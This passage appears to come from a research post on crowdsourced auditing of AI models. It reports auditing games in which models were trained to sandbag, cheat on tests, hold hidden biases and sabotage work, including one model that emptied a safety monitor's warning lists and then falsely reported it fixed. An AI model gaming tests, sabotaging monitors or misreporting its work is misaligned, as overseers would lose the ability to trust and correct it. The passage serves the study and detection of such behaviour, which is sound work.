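Feature labels did make a large difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had a list of active features, with labels about AI governance and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8 of 16 runs by continuing to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Two of the prompt-writing tools still did better, with 15 successes each.

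Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The agent's list contained a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A better label wouldn't have helped. A programming teacher who has marked a lot of homework might have thought to test for it.

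### When people do the auditing

Human auditors have had mixed results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which might let a dangerous model pass as harmless. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had classified two correctly.

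The opposing team had given the models distracting habits unrelated to sandbagging, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These habits made harmless models look suspicious, and at first the auditors accused all three. A crowd looking for anything odd would probably make the same mistake many times.

After the game, the researchers looked at the features of the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active ones concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which looked like weak evidence of sandbagging. But in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature on the tests had a label about explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model hadn't openly refused anything. An auditor could easily have accused that model of sandbagging because of the label. Taylor and colleagues still disagreed about whether features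 would have helped.

A person did much better in an easier game in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models and wrote reports on them. One researcher then used the agent's output to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

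The agent's overall reports and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder bad behaviour, had hidden this evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a user asked the model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs it searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

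A volunteer who can program could do some of this reading without knowing anything about features. But volunteers may not be needed for long, because a program that showed the worst transcripts instead of the average might have caught the other two saboteurs by itself.

### Features compared with simpler tools

An auditor who already knows what to look for may be better off with a linear probe. To make one, a researcher collects examples with and without the thing in question, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains a direction w that separates them in the model's activity. For a new request with activity x, the probe calculates

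score = w · x + b

where b is a fixed offset. A high score means that the request resembles the harmful examples. Nobody has to label any features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in requests unlike those used in training. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods also matched autoencoders at identifying misleading correlations and poor-quality data, although the researchers did not rule out other uses.

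These results are strong evidence against using features to monitor a known danger. They matter less when an auditor is looking for a problem nobody has thought of, because a probe can't be trained without examples of it. With the model that opposed AI regulation, a list of features did suggest where to look. But that was one success in a benchmark where features mostly didn't help, so it is weak support for paying a crowd to improve millions of labels.

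If probes are the better tool, volunteers might help more by writing examples for them. Native speakers of different languages could write harmful requests in natural phrasing, along with innocent requests that sound similar.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

People who label a model's features need to see its activations, or passages chosen by someone with access to them. Companies keep the weights and activations of their leading models private. A company could publish passages for selected features, but volunteers couldn't test their guesses by typing in their own sentences, and the company would decide which features they saw.

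Private evidence can change an outsider's conclusions. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A crowd reading only the public version could not have reached that view.

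Readers of METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are in a similar position. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial concern, and it applies just as much to showing thousands of volunteers how a new model works.

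Anthropic has given a few outsiders more access. METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 so that it could review the report. In October 2026 the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic gives six people at outside evaluator METR staff-like internal access* (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026). A company could vet a larger group in the same way, but that group would be more like Eyewire II's trained specialists than an open crowd.

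### Short deadlines and hostile volunteers

Labels also go out of date quickly. Features from different models' autoencoders are generally not comparable, as Taylor and colleagues note, so a new model usually needs a new autoencoder and new labels. Their auditors didn't use autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Volunteers would have to wait for that training to finish before they could start labeling.

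A crowd's skill would carry over from one model to the next, but it takes time to acquire. Eyewire players kept improving over tens of hours, whereas the researcher in the sabotage game had two hours for five models. A standing group could train in advance on older models, but people recruited by a public appeal before each release would not have enough time to learn.

Open participation creates another risk, because anyone can join, including someone who wants a dangerous feature to go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker controls 10 per cent of the accounts, and the project assigns three raters to each feature at random. If all three must agree before a feature stays on the list, one hostile vote can remove it. The chance that at least one of the three accounts belongs to the attacker is

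1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If two votes are enough to keep a feature, the attacker must control two of the three accounts to remove it, which happens only 2.8 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore much easier to sabotage, even though it removed nearly all the false alarms in the 34-million-feature example.

Test questions wouldn't expose this attacker, who can answer honestly about everything else. An expert could recheck a random sample of rejected features, but if only a handful were dangerous, the sample would almost certainly miss them. It would be safer to let volunteers add features to an auditor's list but not remove any. The auditor would then have to check all the false alarms, including any that an attacker raised to waste time.

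### Checking the labels that matter

People could still check the few labels an audit depends on. For the refusal feature in the original Llama model, for example, volunteers could read its weaker activations and type in exam questions and polite requests to find out what else activates it. Careful answers for a few hundred such features would also give researchers a reference set for topics like refusal and deception, on which an automated labeller may do badly even if it does well on average.

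Volunteers could also choose between conflicting automated labels. Suppose two language models label the 100,000 candidates and disagree on 5 per cent of them. If three people each spent two minutes on each of the 5,000 disputed features, the work would take 500 hours in total and cost $6,000 at $12 an hour. Foldit's players similarly repair published protein structures that look doubtful. Volunteers should also check a random sample of the labels on which the models agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

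Specialists might add more than ordinary readers. Someone who follows Russian politics might notice a slant that an American crowdworker would miss, and a biologist could tell whether a feature related to growing viruses responds to routine vaccine work or to something more worrying. But audits of biological dangers would need vetted people, since the passages might be dangerous to publish.

The best evidence for using people with subject knowledge comes from a different kind of AI. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an AI player lose a game based on *StarCraft II* and looked for errors in its reasoning, using a diagram that showed some of the moves it had considered and what it predicted would happen after each. Someone who knows the rules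 can see, for example, that the AI could not get the two new soldiers of a certain type that it predicted, because it had only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round.

All the participants had the same diagram, but about half also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's debriefings. They wrote down what the AI had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before moving to the next. The others only described what the AI had done, then explored the diagram as they liked.

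| Average per person | Structured procedure | Free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 10 known errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of errors that people found, without making their reports less accurate. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* also reports that people who explored without a procedure had varied widely in how well they did. A volunteer audit should therefore tell people what to examine and in what order, which takes far less effort than recruiting three times as many volunteers.

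Even with the procedure, most reports were wrong. Ten people would submit about 132 reports, of which roughly 108 would be false alarms and many of the others duplicates. In a real audit, somebody would have to sort these without the list of known errors that the researchers used. The researchers had also exaggerated some of the errors to make them noticeable. The game's rulebook made mistakes clear, and the choice between object and background in *Salient ImageNet* was nearly as clear. A language model has no such rulebook, so its mistakes are seldom as clear.

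### Contests on open models

Contests avoid several of these difficulties. If the organisers plant a behaviour in an open model, they know the right answer, so they can score entries much more reliably than anyone can score a feature label, and they can reject a saboteur's wrong answers. Players can also inspect the weights and work without a release deadline.

Much of the material for a contest already exists. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, and Taylor and colleagues released theirs with a demonstration game that anyone can play online. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists an open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. These are good for practice, but their hidden behaviours are public, so a serious contest needs new models. A small laboratory could make them. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model write either 6,000 conversations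 or 40,000 documents, then trained Llama on them.

The contest should include harmless models with odd habits, as the sandbagging game did, or players will learn to accuse every model. It should also use several methods of planting behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and a technique that worked well on one type often failed on another. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that develop during normal training, so a winning method would still need testing on real problems.

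The most valuable result would be a new method. AuditBench's agent did no better when it had a tool for making a model continue plain text, and it never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The success rate rose to 58 per cent when the researchers built software that tried many texts automatically. A player's good idea could be turned into a tool in the same way, and auditors could then use it on private models that the player will never see. The 2012 brain-mapping contest worked this way.

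A crowdsourced audit needs many people to try but only one or two to succeed, so it doesn't matter much if most leave after a week. The organisers should also enter a current AI agent. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent may already find whatever the players can.
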